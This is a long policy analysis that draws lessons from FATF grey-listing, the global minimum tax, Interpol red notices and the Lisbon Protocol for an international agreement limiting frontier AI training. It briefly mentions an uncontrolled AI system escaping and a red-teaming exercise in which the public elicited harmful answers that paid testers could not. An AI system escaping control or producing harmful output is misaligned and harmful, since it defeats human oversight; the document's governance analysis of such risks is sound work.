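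*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) attributes compliance to banks moving money away from listed countries, which raised the cost of refusing. Morse also found that countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, which fits that explanation. Banks may not be the only cause, because FATF did not choose countries at random and listed countries also got more advice and attention. But the listed countries started from behind. None had a strong law in 2009, while about a fifth of the others did.

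Countries have found it easier to pass laws against money laundering than to enforce them. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to criminalize money laundering. Yet leaked records showed that staff at HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. In the least developed countries, assessors gave low effectiveness grades to 84% of the outcomes they examined, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

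It is harder to tell whether any of this reduced crime. Nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder, and Zerden points out that Morse's book doesn't test whether illicit flows fell. Morse told her UCLA audience that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later had fewer and less deadly attacks. She would not claim the laws were the cause, since a government worried about terrorism probably does many other things too.

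### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate is in Kida and Paetzold (2021), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Because listed countries differ from others in ways that affect investors, such as their credit ratings, Kida and Paetzold had an algorithm search 2,842 possible control variables for the ones that best predicted either capital inflows or grey-listing. With these controls, they found that inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP in the quarters around a listing (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). A country that produces $25 billion a quarter would receive about $1.9 billion less in each of those quarters.

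That is as bad as some financial crises, but there are reasons to think the estimate is too high. Grey-listing periods made up only 0.7% of the observations. The estimate shrinks to 4.8% when it counts just one quarter on each side of the announcement. In a simpler comparison, money leaving the country also fell, by about 3% of GDP, which offset part of the loss.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also finds a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date when FATF published its decision. Countries that FATF removed from the list regained only 40% to 70% of what they had lost, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

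Even these results depend on which countries a study includes. Morse estimated that bank lending fell by about 15%, using 656 quarterly observations. When other researchers extended the data to 2,680 observations, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Banks have dozens of other lists to consult and can buy detailed information on individual customers, so they may pay less attention to FATF than governments suppose. The typical loss is plausibly real but modest, and finance ministers may reform partly because they expect something worse. That fear can influence governments for a long time, but it has less effect on those that have checked how large the losses usually are.

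Some of the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Morse said that Caribbean countries where four or five international banks once did business now often have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Other rules also contributed to the loss of banks, including the capital requirements agreed at Basel. FATF has begun to respond. In October its members agreed to tailor assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

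### Hidden deposits moved until most havens joined

In a separate campaign against tax havens, the G20, a group of the largest economies, threatened in April 2009 to sanction any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties promising to share bank information on request. Havens signed more than 300 such treaties by the end of the year. But they could choose their treaty partners, and a haven could get seven of its 12 from the Nordic countries, because Greenland and the Faroe Islands counted separately from Denmark.

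Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured the treaties' effect using data on how much the residents of each country kept in the banks of each haven. A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. The owners moved this money to havens that had no treaty with their own country instead of bringing it home, so the havens that had cooperated least gained business. In an earlier version of the paper, Johannesen and Zucman concluded that most evaders had not reacted at all.

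The treaties were weak because a tax office could only ask about a particular person it already suspected. The United States had more success with a 2010 law that required foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Other governments then agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks identify foreign customers and report their balances and income every year. Tax offices exchange the reports automatically. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including Switzerland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands.

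This worked much better. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* by the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates that offshore tax evasion by households fell by a factor of about three in less than ten years. Households still keep wealth worth roughly a tenth of world GDP offshore, but they hide only about a quarter of it from tax offices, down from nearly all of it a decade earlier. The one-quarter figure is a central estimate that depends on assumptions about how honestly banks report, which nobody can observe directly.

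Money still moved to whatever the rules left out. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that the new standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by more than a tenth, but that deposits rose in the United States, which has not joined the standard and sends other countries less information than it receives. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) estimated that about a quarter of the money that left havens went into property, which the standard did not cover.

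### Who collects the missing tax

Companies avoid tax differently, by legally booking their profits in a low-tax country. In October 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions agreed that groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay 15% in every country where they make a profit. Each participating country passes its own law, and there is no global tax office. The laws fit together so that if one country taxes a group's profits below 15%, another collects the difference.

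If a French group earns €100 million in a haven that taxes profits at 5%, it pays €5 million there, which is €10 million short of the minimum. The table shows who collects the rest.

| What countries have adopted | Who collects the missing €10 million |
|---|---|
| The haven has its own top-up tax | The haven |
| The haven has none, but France taxes its groups' foreign profits up to 15% | France |
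| Neither has acted | Participating countries where the group has subsidiaries |

In the last case, the countries divide the money according to their shares of the group's employees and of its buildings and equipment, with the two shares weighted equally. If Germany has 60% of the employees and 40% of the buildings and equipment, it gets €5 million. The rules also exempt some profit that reflects real activity in the haven. If the group's staff and buildings there exempted €20 million of profit, the missing tax would be €8 million.

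The order of the rows is clever because a haven loses revenue by holding out, however few other havens have joined. If it refuses to raise its tax, the company pays just as much, and the money goes to France. A single large home country can therefore change a haven's calculation, whereas a trade ban like the one in the ozone treaty becomes persuasive only when enough countries belong. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups in 2025. The Bahamas, Barbados and the United Arab Emirates adopted top-up taxes too. Havens can still compete by returning some of the revenue to companies as grants or certain tax credits, so the minimum tax has reduced the competition but not ended it.

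### The exemption for American groups

In January 2025 Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. Congress then drafted a tax on investors from countries that applied the new rules to American companies. In June the other G7 members agreed to exempt corporate groups with an American parent company, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. In January 2026 the wider group of more than 140 jurisdictions accepted this as a "side-by-side" arrangement.

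Under the arrangement, France can no longer collect the missing tax on an American group's profits in a haven, but the haven still can if it has its own top-up tax. The United States has its own minimum tax of about 14% on foreign profits, but it applies the tax to the combined profits from all countries. Suppose an American group earns $100 million in the haven, taxed at 5%, and $100 million in Germany, taxed at 30%. The group has paid $35 million on $200 million, or 17.5%, so it owes the United States nothing more. If the haven has no top-up tax, nobody collects the missing $10 million.

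The exemption also weakens the incentive that made havens cooperate. A haven that repealed its top-up tax would still lose money on French groups, but it would become more attractive to American ones.

American officials argue that their companies already face a minimum tax and shouldn't face two. That is a fair objection, but no small country could have won the argument by threatening other countries' investors. The pattern is similar for bank information. Enforcement of money-laundering standards is less one-sided, since Zerden, citing Morse, reports that at least 18 official American allies have appeared on FATF's lists. The United States has never appeared on them. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October and plans to publish it in December 2026.

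### What the comparison means for AI

Similar pressure would work well on a small country that hosts AI developers, because it needs foreign chips much as Nauru needed foreign banks. AI inspectors would have an easier job in one respect, since they can count chips but could not count laundered money.

This process would be too slow for AI. Reviews come about once a decade, Côte d'Ivoire needed two years to leave the list, and the listed countries Morse studied took up to five years to pass their laws. In five years, a hidden cluster of 770 H100s could complete sixty training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A list of permissive AI hosts would therefore need to take effect within days of a finding, which leaves less time to hear the accused government's side. The authority could make up for that by hearing an appeal within weeks and restoring supplies at once if it was wrong.

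Private companies would probably overreact to an AI agreement, as banks did. Some chip sellers already overreacted after the American rule on remote access. The agreement could reduce this by publishing exactly which sales are safe, so that sellers have no reason to drop a whole country.

The largest difference is what one remaining haven can do. Suppose ten havens each hide $100 billion and nine of them start to report. If owners move 40% of the $900 billion to the tenth haven and declare the rest, the hidden total falls from $1,000 billion to $460 billion. Governments can tax the other $540 billion, even though the tenth haven now hides more than four times as much as before.

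If ten countries are willing to host a project to build superintelligence and nine change their minds, the developer goes to the tenth. Preventing a disaster depends on the least strict country, so the nine refusals only delay the project, though they may do more if the tenth country has no data centre large enough.

Partial coverage would help more if governments approved dangerous projects only by mistake. With the illustrative 2% yearly chance per host used earlier, closing nine of ten independent hosts would reduce the yearly risk from 18% to 2%. But a developer who is looking for permission will go wherever it is easiest to get. The real benefit of partial coverage lies between those two cases, and it is larger for projects that need 77,000 chips than for those that need 770.

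Governments can also correct tax mistakes later, which they could not do after an uncontrolled AI system had escaped. If a country finds out in 2030 that a company underpaid in 2027, it can send a bill with interest. The minimum tax works by taking away the haven's reward, and members of an AI agreement could do the same by banning the sale of any model trained above the limit. The ban would not stop a government's own project or a developer who gives the model away.

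Exempting American companies would weaken an AI training limit far more than it weakens the minimum tax. The tax still raises money from European and Asian groups, but a training limit that exempted American developers would leave out the country with most of the world's AI computing power, and China would have little reason to accept it.

### What the havens kept

The havens that gave in still govern themselves. Switzerland now reports foreigners' accounts to their home countries, but in most cases it still keeps its own residents' accounts secret from Swiss tax offices. Its voters approved the minimum tax in a June 2023 referendum, with 78.5% in favour. Bermuda still has no personal income tax. No haven had to change its electoral system, courts or schools, and a Swiss citizen who dislikes the new rules can campaign against them or move away. This is the best evidence so far that outsiders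 can enforce a common minimum on reluctant countries without governing them.

FATF has also never had police or taxes of its own, but its task has grown steadily. Its founders gave it a mandate of one year, and in 2019 its members made the mandate open-ended. It added terrorist financing in 2001, then the financing of weapons programmes, and later cryptocurrency. Its British president has now made fraud a priority. Each addition answered a real problem, but most of the countries that have to follow the standards had no vote on these additions. The standards also require governments to watch where their citizens' money goes, and some governments have used the resulting laws against charities and critics.

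## Keeping authoritarian states from abusing the enforcement tools

Members of an AI agreement would have to share information about people and equipment, and some members would be governments that jail their critics. Such a government could misuse the agreement's tools even if the authority that runs them never tried to become permanent. Worldwide systems for policing and financial regulation have included repressive governments for decades, and some of those governments have used the systems to chase opponents abroad or silence them at home.

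### Red notices and diffusions

Interpol, the international police organisation, has 196 member countries and does not make arrests. A red notice is a request to police worldwide to find a person and, where their law allows it, hold that person while the requesting country seeks extradition. Interpol's headquarters in Lyon checks the request before publishing it. A diffusion can make the same request, but the requesting country sends it directly to the countries it chooses. Neither is an arrest warrant. Friling Law's *How To Challenge Politically Motivated And Abusive INTERPOL Red Notices* (2026) explains that each country decides what legal effect to give them. Police in one country may therefore detain a traveller whom police in another would let through.

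Article 3 of Interpol's constitution forbids activities "of a political, military, religious or racial character", and Article 2 commits Interpol to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many requests involve both politics and ordinary crime, as when a government charges an opposition politician with fraud. Interpol then decides which element predominates by looking at the charges, the person's position and the requesting country's record.

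A task force at headquarters applies these rules to incoming requests. Anyone who thinks Interpol holds data on them can also complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), whose seven members are elected by the member countries. McHenry and Kamara (2025), in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, told member countries that the commission can decide only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules, not whether an accusation is true.

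The number of Interpol red notices has nearly doubled in ten years, from 10,904 in 2015, according to la diaria's *Alerta roja para los opositores*. The recent figures below come mainly from Grossman Young's *Turkish Announcement on the Return of Internationally Wanted Suspects Raises Questions*, from McHenry and Kamara, and from *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, an investigation of leaked Interpol files by the French news organisation Disclose and the BBC.

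| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Red notices published in 2024 | 15,548 |
| Red notices published in 2025 | 19,568 |
| Red notices in circulation | about 86,000 |
| Notices and diffusions that headquarters refused or cancelled in 2024 | 2,462 |
| Requests from individuals that the commission accepted in 2024 | 2,586 |
| People whose files the commission had removed in 2024 | at least 322 |

Most refusals had nothing to do with politics. NGM, an Australian law firm, reports that 194 of the 2,462 were based on Article 3 and 111 on Article 2. The other 2,157 were for reasons such as missing information or a lack of cooperation from the requesting country.

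Nobody knows how many political notices get through. The commission found that about 60% of the data it reviewed in response to deletion requests broke the rules, but people with the strongest cases are the most likely to complain. Complaints also miss some abuses. Fewer than a tenth of red notices are public, so many people learn of theirs only when an officer stops them at a border, and others cannot afford a lawyer.

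### People whom the checks failed

Bill Browder, an American-born British investor, once ran a large fund in Russia. His lawyer, Sergei Magnitsky, accused officials of a $230 million tax fraud and died in a Moscow prison in 2009. Browder then persuaded the US Congress to impose sanctions on the people he held responsible. In 2013 Interpol deleted Russia's request to locate him because it was mainly political, and later refused to issue a red notice. Russia sent a diffusion in 2017, which reached other countries before Interpol deleted it. In May 2018 police in Madrid detained Browder, who was rich and well known, over a Russian warrant that was no longer valid, and released him within hours.

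Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist, had neither advantage. He was flying from Turkey towards Amsterdam in July 2021 when Moroccan police detained him in Casablanca on a Chinese red notice. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but Morocco's highest court approved his extradition that December anyway. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that he spent 43 months in jail before Morocco freed him in 2025. Once police have arrested someone, the extradition case can continue on the requesting government's own papers, even if Interpol cancels the notice.

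In September 2026 Spanish police detained Munimul Islam, a Bangladeshi businessman who lives in Britain, as he arrived in Barcelona on a family holiday. Myanmar's military-backed government wanted him over a dispute inside the local American Chamber of Commerce. It later cancelled its Interpol red notice and conceded that it lacked the evidence to support extradition, according to Boston 25 News' *Myanmar drops extradition case against AmCham ex-board member, cancels Interpol red notice*.

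Democracies occasionally misuse the system too. Interpol took 13 years to delete a notice that Japan had obtained against Paul Watson, an activist who obstructs whaling ships. He spent five months of that time in a Greenland prison.

### What the reforms changed

Interpol has tried to fix this. It created the task force in 2016, and the commission has worked under a stronger statute since 2017. The statute sets deadlines of four months for requests to see data and nine months for requests to delete them. Interpol can also put a country under "corrective measures", which means extra checks on what that country sends. It announced these measures against Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

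Interpol's checks stop some abuse. Its headquarters refused or cancelled 54% more notices and diffusions in 2024 than in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that headquarters blocked 14 Russian requests between January and April 2024. Seven of them named judges or the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest. Yet the leaked files also show that Russia had more notices in circulation than any other country in September 2024, and that close to half of the Russian files the commission reviewed that year broke the rules. Disclose reports that Interpol has since lifted the measures against Russia. It never imposed any on Turkey, although a confidential memo from January 2025 described an unusually high share of improper Turkish requests.

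Governments under closer scrutiny also switched to tools that Interpol checks less. Its network lets one country's police write directly to another's. In 2023 the Moscow bureau used it to ask Germany and Armenia to search their immigration registers for Armen Aramyan, and left out that he was a journalist in exile. Turkish police gave Moscow detailed information about two opponents of Putin, one of them while Russia was under corrective measures. Belarus used the database of stolen cars to report the car of the opposition activist Veronika Tsepkalo, and in August 2024 border police arrested her as she drove from Albania to Greece.

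Interpol then changed its rules in 2024 and 2025 to bar headquarters and the commission from reading the messages unless a recipient agrees or somebody reports a possible violation. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) describes the system as effectively free from oversight. Police forces have good reasons to keep messages about live investigations private. But members sent more than 28 million messages in 2021, and a person whom police traced through one may never find out.

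Review is slow as well. The chair of the commission told members in November 2025 that she expected delays to get worse that year before new staff brought them down. Headquarters must now tell the commission within 45 days whether it holds data on a complainant, whereas some replies in 2024 took six months. But the commission must also wait for any assessment headquarters is carrying out, which Bromund and colleagues point out has no firm deadline. As a result, a person jailed awaiting extradition could lose the emergency relief that the statute promises.

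The commission's independence also depends on governments, which nominate its candidates. In December 2026 members elected Padmini Singh, the serving director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, which is also India's Interpol bureau, according to DT Next's *India's Padmini Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel*. She may judge every case fairly, but a dissident who complains about a national police force might prefer judges from outside such forces.

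At the same meeting, Interpol's members agreed to connect their border and police systems to its databases for real-time checks, according to Infobae's *Interpol aprueba en Hong Kong un marco unificado para acelerar la captura* (2026). This will help catch murderers at airports, but false notices will also reach every connected airport sooner, while a complaint against one still takes months.

### How rules on terrorist money reached charities

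On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. The Council could act so fast because the resolution does not define terrorism. UN members have been negotiating a general treaty with an agreed definition since 2000 but have not finished, so each government has been free to use its own. Tajikistan, with ten million people, had the third-largest number of red notices in 2024, and la diaria describes how Central Asian governments use charges of terrorism or extremism to pursue anti-corruption activists and careless users of social media.

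A month after Resolution 1373, FATF turned to charities. What is now its Recommendation 8 described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist financing. Some really had been fronts. But governments that wanted to control charities could now say that an international standard required it:

- **Turkey.** FATF's assessors criticised Turkey in 2019. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law whose title refers to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, though most of its articles concern other matters. The law increased inspections of associations and let the interior minister suspend officials whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences. Turkish prosecutors have brought such charges against journalists and human rights lawyers.
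- **India.** Parliament widened the main anti-terrorism law in 2012, partly to meet FATF's standards. In September 2020 investigators froze the bank accounts of Amnesty International's Indian branch during a money-laundering investigation, and the branch closed. The government said that Amnesty had broken the rules on foreign donations.
- **Serbia.** In July 2020 journalists revealed that the agency against money laundering had asked banks for the account records of 37 organisations and 20 people, among them investigative reporters. Serbia had left the grey list a year earlier, after strengthening the powers that the agency used.

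FATF responded to the problem by dropping the words "particularly vulnerable" from the recommendation in 2016. In November 2023 it rewrote the recommendation to require governments to first identify which organisations are at risk, apply "focused, proportionate and risk-based" measures only to those, and avoid disrupting legitimate work. Assessors can now mark a country down for treating charities too harshly.

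The revision gives charities a new argument, but the penalties for ignoring it look weak. When FATF grey-listed Turkey in 2021, it urged the government not to discourage legitimate charities, yet it took Turkey off the list in 2024 with the law still in force. That year it also rated India only partially compliant with Recommendation 8 but placed the country in its best overall category. A charity also cannot appeal to FATF about its own case the way a wanted person can appeal to Interpol's commission.

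### The case for keeping these tools

Without these enforcement tools, many dangerous people would be safe from arrest once they crossed a border. In a six-month operation in 2025, investigators from 17 countries sought 184 high-priority fugitives, arrested 85 and located 18 others, according to INTERPOL's *International fugitive hunt leads to 85 arrests* (2025). The Rio Times' *Interpol Hunt Leads to 21 Fugitive Arrests* (2026) reports that INTERPOL counts more than 280 arrests from its fugitive programmes so far in 2026, and that the targets of the latest operation were wanted for crimes such as murder, child sexual abuse and drug trafficking.

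Interpol has had less success tracing criminal money. Its new silver notice asks police to trace criminal assets. *Crime asset alert goes permanent* (2026) reports that the notice covered $2.5 billion in its pilot phase, and that members had identified about $55 million of this, or 2%, when they made it permanent. Interpol could argue that the scheme, at less than two years old, is too new to judge.

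Defenders also have a strong argument against expelling the worst abusers. Russia and China have real murderers to find, and murderers from other countries hide there. The case for including them in an AI agreement is even stronger, because a government outside it could host the forbidden project. The agreement's designers therefore have to assume that some members will abuse whatever tools it gives them.

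### What a repressive member could do with AI enforcement

If a register of chips also recorded who rents them, a government could use it to find the data centre that hosts an exiled broadcaster, then attack or sue the owner. The government could also raid a newspaper's offices at home under the pretext of looking for undeclared chips. The register needs to list only the chips' type, number, owner and location, and the authority can keep it without giving members a copy.

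Lists of researchers are more dangerous. An authority that monitored the leading companies and conferences would have tens of thousands of names. If the list included employers and addresses, a government could learn from it everything that Moscow wanted to know about Aramyan. It could identify emigrants who work on sensitive projects and threaten the relatives they left behind. It could also refuse passports to specialists who are still at home. Even a list kept for legitimate purposes might leak. Iran has accused international inspectors of passing on the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated, though it has published no proof.

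Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to check that nobody does forbidden research. A government can spoil such interviews, as Iraq did in 2002 and 2003. The Security Council had given weapons inspectors the right to question scientists in private and even to take them abroad with their families, but the first scientists they approached refused to speak without an Iraqi official present, presumably out of fear. A repressive government could also abuse interviews by supplying the interviewer. A Chinese inspector questioning a Chinese-born engineer in California could intimidate her without making a threat if her parents lived in Shanghai. Researchers should be able to refuse an interviewer of a particular nationality and to bring a lawyer.

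Inspectors can also spy. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used a UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A member of an AI agreement could nominate intelligence officers as inspectors, or demand a surprise inspection to see a competitor's designs.

The easiest tool to abuse would be a request to arrest or extradite someone for illegal AI work. A government that now accuses a critic of fraud could accuse her of research towards superintelligence. The charge would alarm foreign police as a terrorism charge does, and few judges could assess it. Because the draft agreement presumes intent, the government would not have to prove what she meant to build.

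### Safeguards and what they cost

Six rules would address most of these failures, though their drawbacks differ. Any delay they cause matters more for AI than for ordinary crime, because a forbidden training run can finish within a month.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of offences | Resolution 1373 left terrorism undefined | New offences wait for an amendment, perhaps for years |
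| Independent review before a request circulates | Police arrested Hasan before Interpol withdrew the notice | About three days per request |
| A right to refuse | Governments return dissidents to the state that is persecuting them | None for stopping a project, but some suspects stay free |
| No automatic execution | A database entry was enough to stop Tsepkalo | Hours for a border officer, weeks or more for a court |
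| Published statistics by country | Interpol won't name the countries behind its notices | None |
| Suspension of abusers | Interpol eased its checks on Russia | The state's genuine requests need another member's support |

A closed list of offences is easier to write for AI than it was for terrorism. It could contain training above the limit, running a hidden cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and smuggling chips to supply either. A false charge of fraud may rest only on documents that the accuser controls, but inspectors can check a charge of illegal training by looking for the hardware. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in a month takes about 770 H100s, and inspectors can ask where they were. The list should leave out research and publication, because no reviewer could reliably tell a real accusation of spreading dangerous ideas from an invented one.

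Reviewing requests in advance requires enough staff. Red Notice Monitor reports that Interpol's task force has 45 people. If they alone had checked the red notices of 2025, each would have handled about 435, or two every working day, not counting diffusions. If an AI authority received 300 arrest requests a year and three reviewers each spent two days on every request, the work would take 1,800 days, enough for eight or nine full-time reviewers. The reviewers should be able to test the evidence, which Interpol's commission cannot do, and governments should not be able to appoint their own serving officials as reviewers.

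Three days is too long to wait if a dangerous training run is about to finish, so the agreement should let inspectors stop a suspicious run at once and have the reviewers check the decision afterwards. Arrests should still wait for the review, because a wrongful arrest is harder to make up for. If inspectors wrongly stopped a run for three days, the owner of 770 rented chips would lose about $110,000, which the authority could repay, but it could not give Hasan back his 43 months. A suspect might escape during the review with a copy of the model on a hard drive. The country where she is could still arrest her under its own law if it had its own evidence, and the members should accept the remaining risk.

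The same review should cover visa bans and requests for information about a person. If it covered only arrests, governments would turn to direct messages, as Russia did. Review would slow routine questions, and police would dislike having an outsider read their messages. The authority could limit the burden by keeping every message and checking a random sample. If it read one in twenty, a government that sent 50 improper messages would have only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) that none of them would be read.

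A more serious drawback of a right to refuse is that a permissive host could use it to shelter real offenders. The 1970 convention against aircraft hijacking deals with this by requiring a country that will not extradite a suspect to submit the case to its own prosecutors. An AI agreement could copy that rule and also require the host to let inspectors shut down the project, whatever happens to the suspect.

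Suspension works only if the abuser's allies cannot block it. Reviewers could follow a fixed rule, such as suspending any state when they find that at least five of its last 20 requests were political. Under that rule, a state that made honest mistakes in 5% of its requests would have about a 0.3% chance of being suspended, while one that abused half of them would have a more than 99% chance. A careful abuser could avoid suspension by mixing a few political requests with many legitimate ones, so reviewers should still publish each refusal with the person's name removed.

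A state suspended for abusing the enforcement tools should lose its right to ask for arrests, interviews and information, but it should still have to admit inspectors and obey the training limit. Otherwise it could escape the limit by persecuting enough dissidents to be suspended. The United States and China will be the hardest to persuade, since under the draft agreement either could veto this rule, and both would have to accept that reviewers could suspend them too.

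## Setting the terms for exit, expiry and revision

A state may decide to leave the agreement after reviewers suspend it for abusing arrest requests, or because its government thinks the authority has gone bad. Either government will blame the authority, so the same terms have to cover both. Those terms must let a state leave but stop it from starting a forbidden training run immediately afterward. People and regions can leave too, and the terms for them are easier to write.

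### Researchers who emigrate

A training ban should apply based on where the training happens, not on the trainer's nationality. If an engineer moves from California to France, each country can prosecute her for illegal training on its own territory, so neither has a safety reason to stop her at the border.

The hard case is when one of the few people who know how to build the most advanced systems moves to a non-party. Scher and colleagues think there are probably only hundreds of these people. Governments have trapped people because of what they knew before. The Soviet Union, for example, refused exit visas to many Jews on the grounds that they knew state secrets.

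The MIRI draft suggests monitoring the jobs of people who once worked on restricted research, though it doesn't forbid travel. A former OpenAI engineer who now runs a bakery could stay on a monitoring list for life, so the authority should delete names after a few years without AI work.

Paying researchers is a gentler way to keep them away from forbidden projects. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying all of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion, about the price of 77,000 H100s. The money wouldn't deter someone who believes that superintelligence will cure every disease from joining a forbidden project, but members could still refuse to sell chips to her new employer.

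The right to leave also helps inspectors. Under the draft, members offer asylum and travel documents to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer on a secret project is more likely to report it if she can get her children out first. If a member stops its AI specialists from travelling, the others should treat that as a reason to inspect it.

### Regions that become states

The Soviet Union signed START, a treaty with the United States to cut long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991. By the end of December it no longer existed, and four new states had its missiles. Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* gives these figures for the three besides Russia:

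| State | Strategic warheads in 1991 | Last one left |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,410 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 100 | November 1996 |

On 23 May 1992 Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol. The four former Soviet states agreed that they "shall assume the obligations" of the Soviet Union under START (Atomic Archive, *Lisbon Protocol (1992)*). The treaty's references to Soviet national territory now meant the combined territory of all four, so American inspectors kept their rights in each of them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons.

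In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament offered to dismantle only 42% of the warheads, and only in return for security assurances and money. The United States then agreed to help pay for dismantling the weapons, and Russia agreed to send back some of the warheads' uranium as reactor fuel. Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994. That day the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders, and gave the same assurances to Belarus and Kazakhstan.

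Hoffman's *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* explains that American negotiators chose the word "assurances" deliberately. An assurance describes what a state will refrain from doing, while a guarantee obliges it to act if another state attacks. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the Budapest Memorandum obliged nobody to respond. In a December 2024 poll, 73% of Ukrainians wanted nuclear weapons back. Belarus has hosted Russian nuclear weapons since 2023 and blames the West for not keeping the Budapest promises.

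Hoffman concludes that no government should offer such assurances again. According to the Belfer Center, Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, still thought that giving up the weapons had been the right choice. Ukraine never gained operational control of the missiles, which supports his view. But any government that watched what happened next will want more than a promise. *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), by the Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case, looks for wording that would commit other states to help.

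Treaty inheritance worked after the Soviet breakup, since the new states took over START and all the weapons left their territory within five years. But the security assurances Ukraine received in return failed. A region that secedes from a member of an AI agreement would get a better deal than Ukraine did, because the training limit would also bind the country it left, whereas Russia kept its weapons. The new state could also keep its data centres under the same inspectors. The agreement should make it a member from its first day, with a vote and the same right to withdraw as every other member.

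Inspectors also need access before other governments have decided whether to recognise the new state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants since the 1970s, although Taiwan is no longer a member. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement from the start, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### Conditions for loosening the limit

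Fewer states will want to leave a treaty if it has a relaxation condition, a clause that loosens the limit once the danger has fallen. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons, ozone and climate and found none that lists conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a training limit, while some less capable states stay outside. No member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good relaxation condition then has four properties, in order of importance:

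1. **Accuracy.** It is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to game it or opponents of AI try to block it.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty.** A state whose view of AI changes has a plausible way out.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone can tell whether it has been met.
4. **Precedent.** Something like it has worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke grades six candidates as follows:

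| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

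Preparedness means safety research together with society's ability to cope with AI. Which condition comes first depends on how the four properties are weighted. If a high rating counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, a fixed time limit comes first with 9 points when all four properties have equal weight. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness comes first with 23 points and the time limit gets 19. Finke gives no numbers, and slightly different weights could change the result again.

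Nobody yet knows how to measure preparedness. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but a government that worries mostly about unemployment may reject the answer. Tests are easier to agree on, but they can mislead. In one experiment that Finke describes, hired testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the hired testers' results would have been met too early.

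Counting incidents has a different weakness, because someone who wants the limit to stay could cause an incident. A period without incidents under the limit would also be weak evidence of what would happen above it.

Finke therefore recommends putting off the choice. The limit would apply for a fixed first period of five years, while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. The members would then have to agree to those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The agreement is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and led to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike that convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start, since AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

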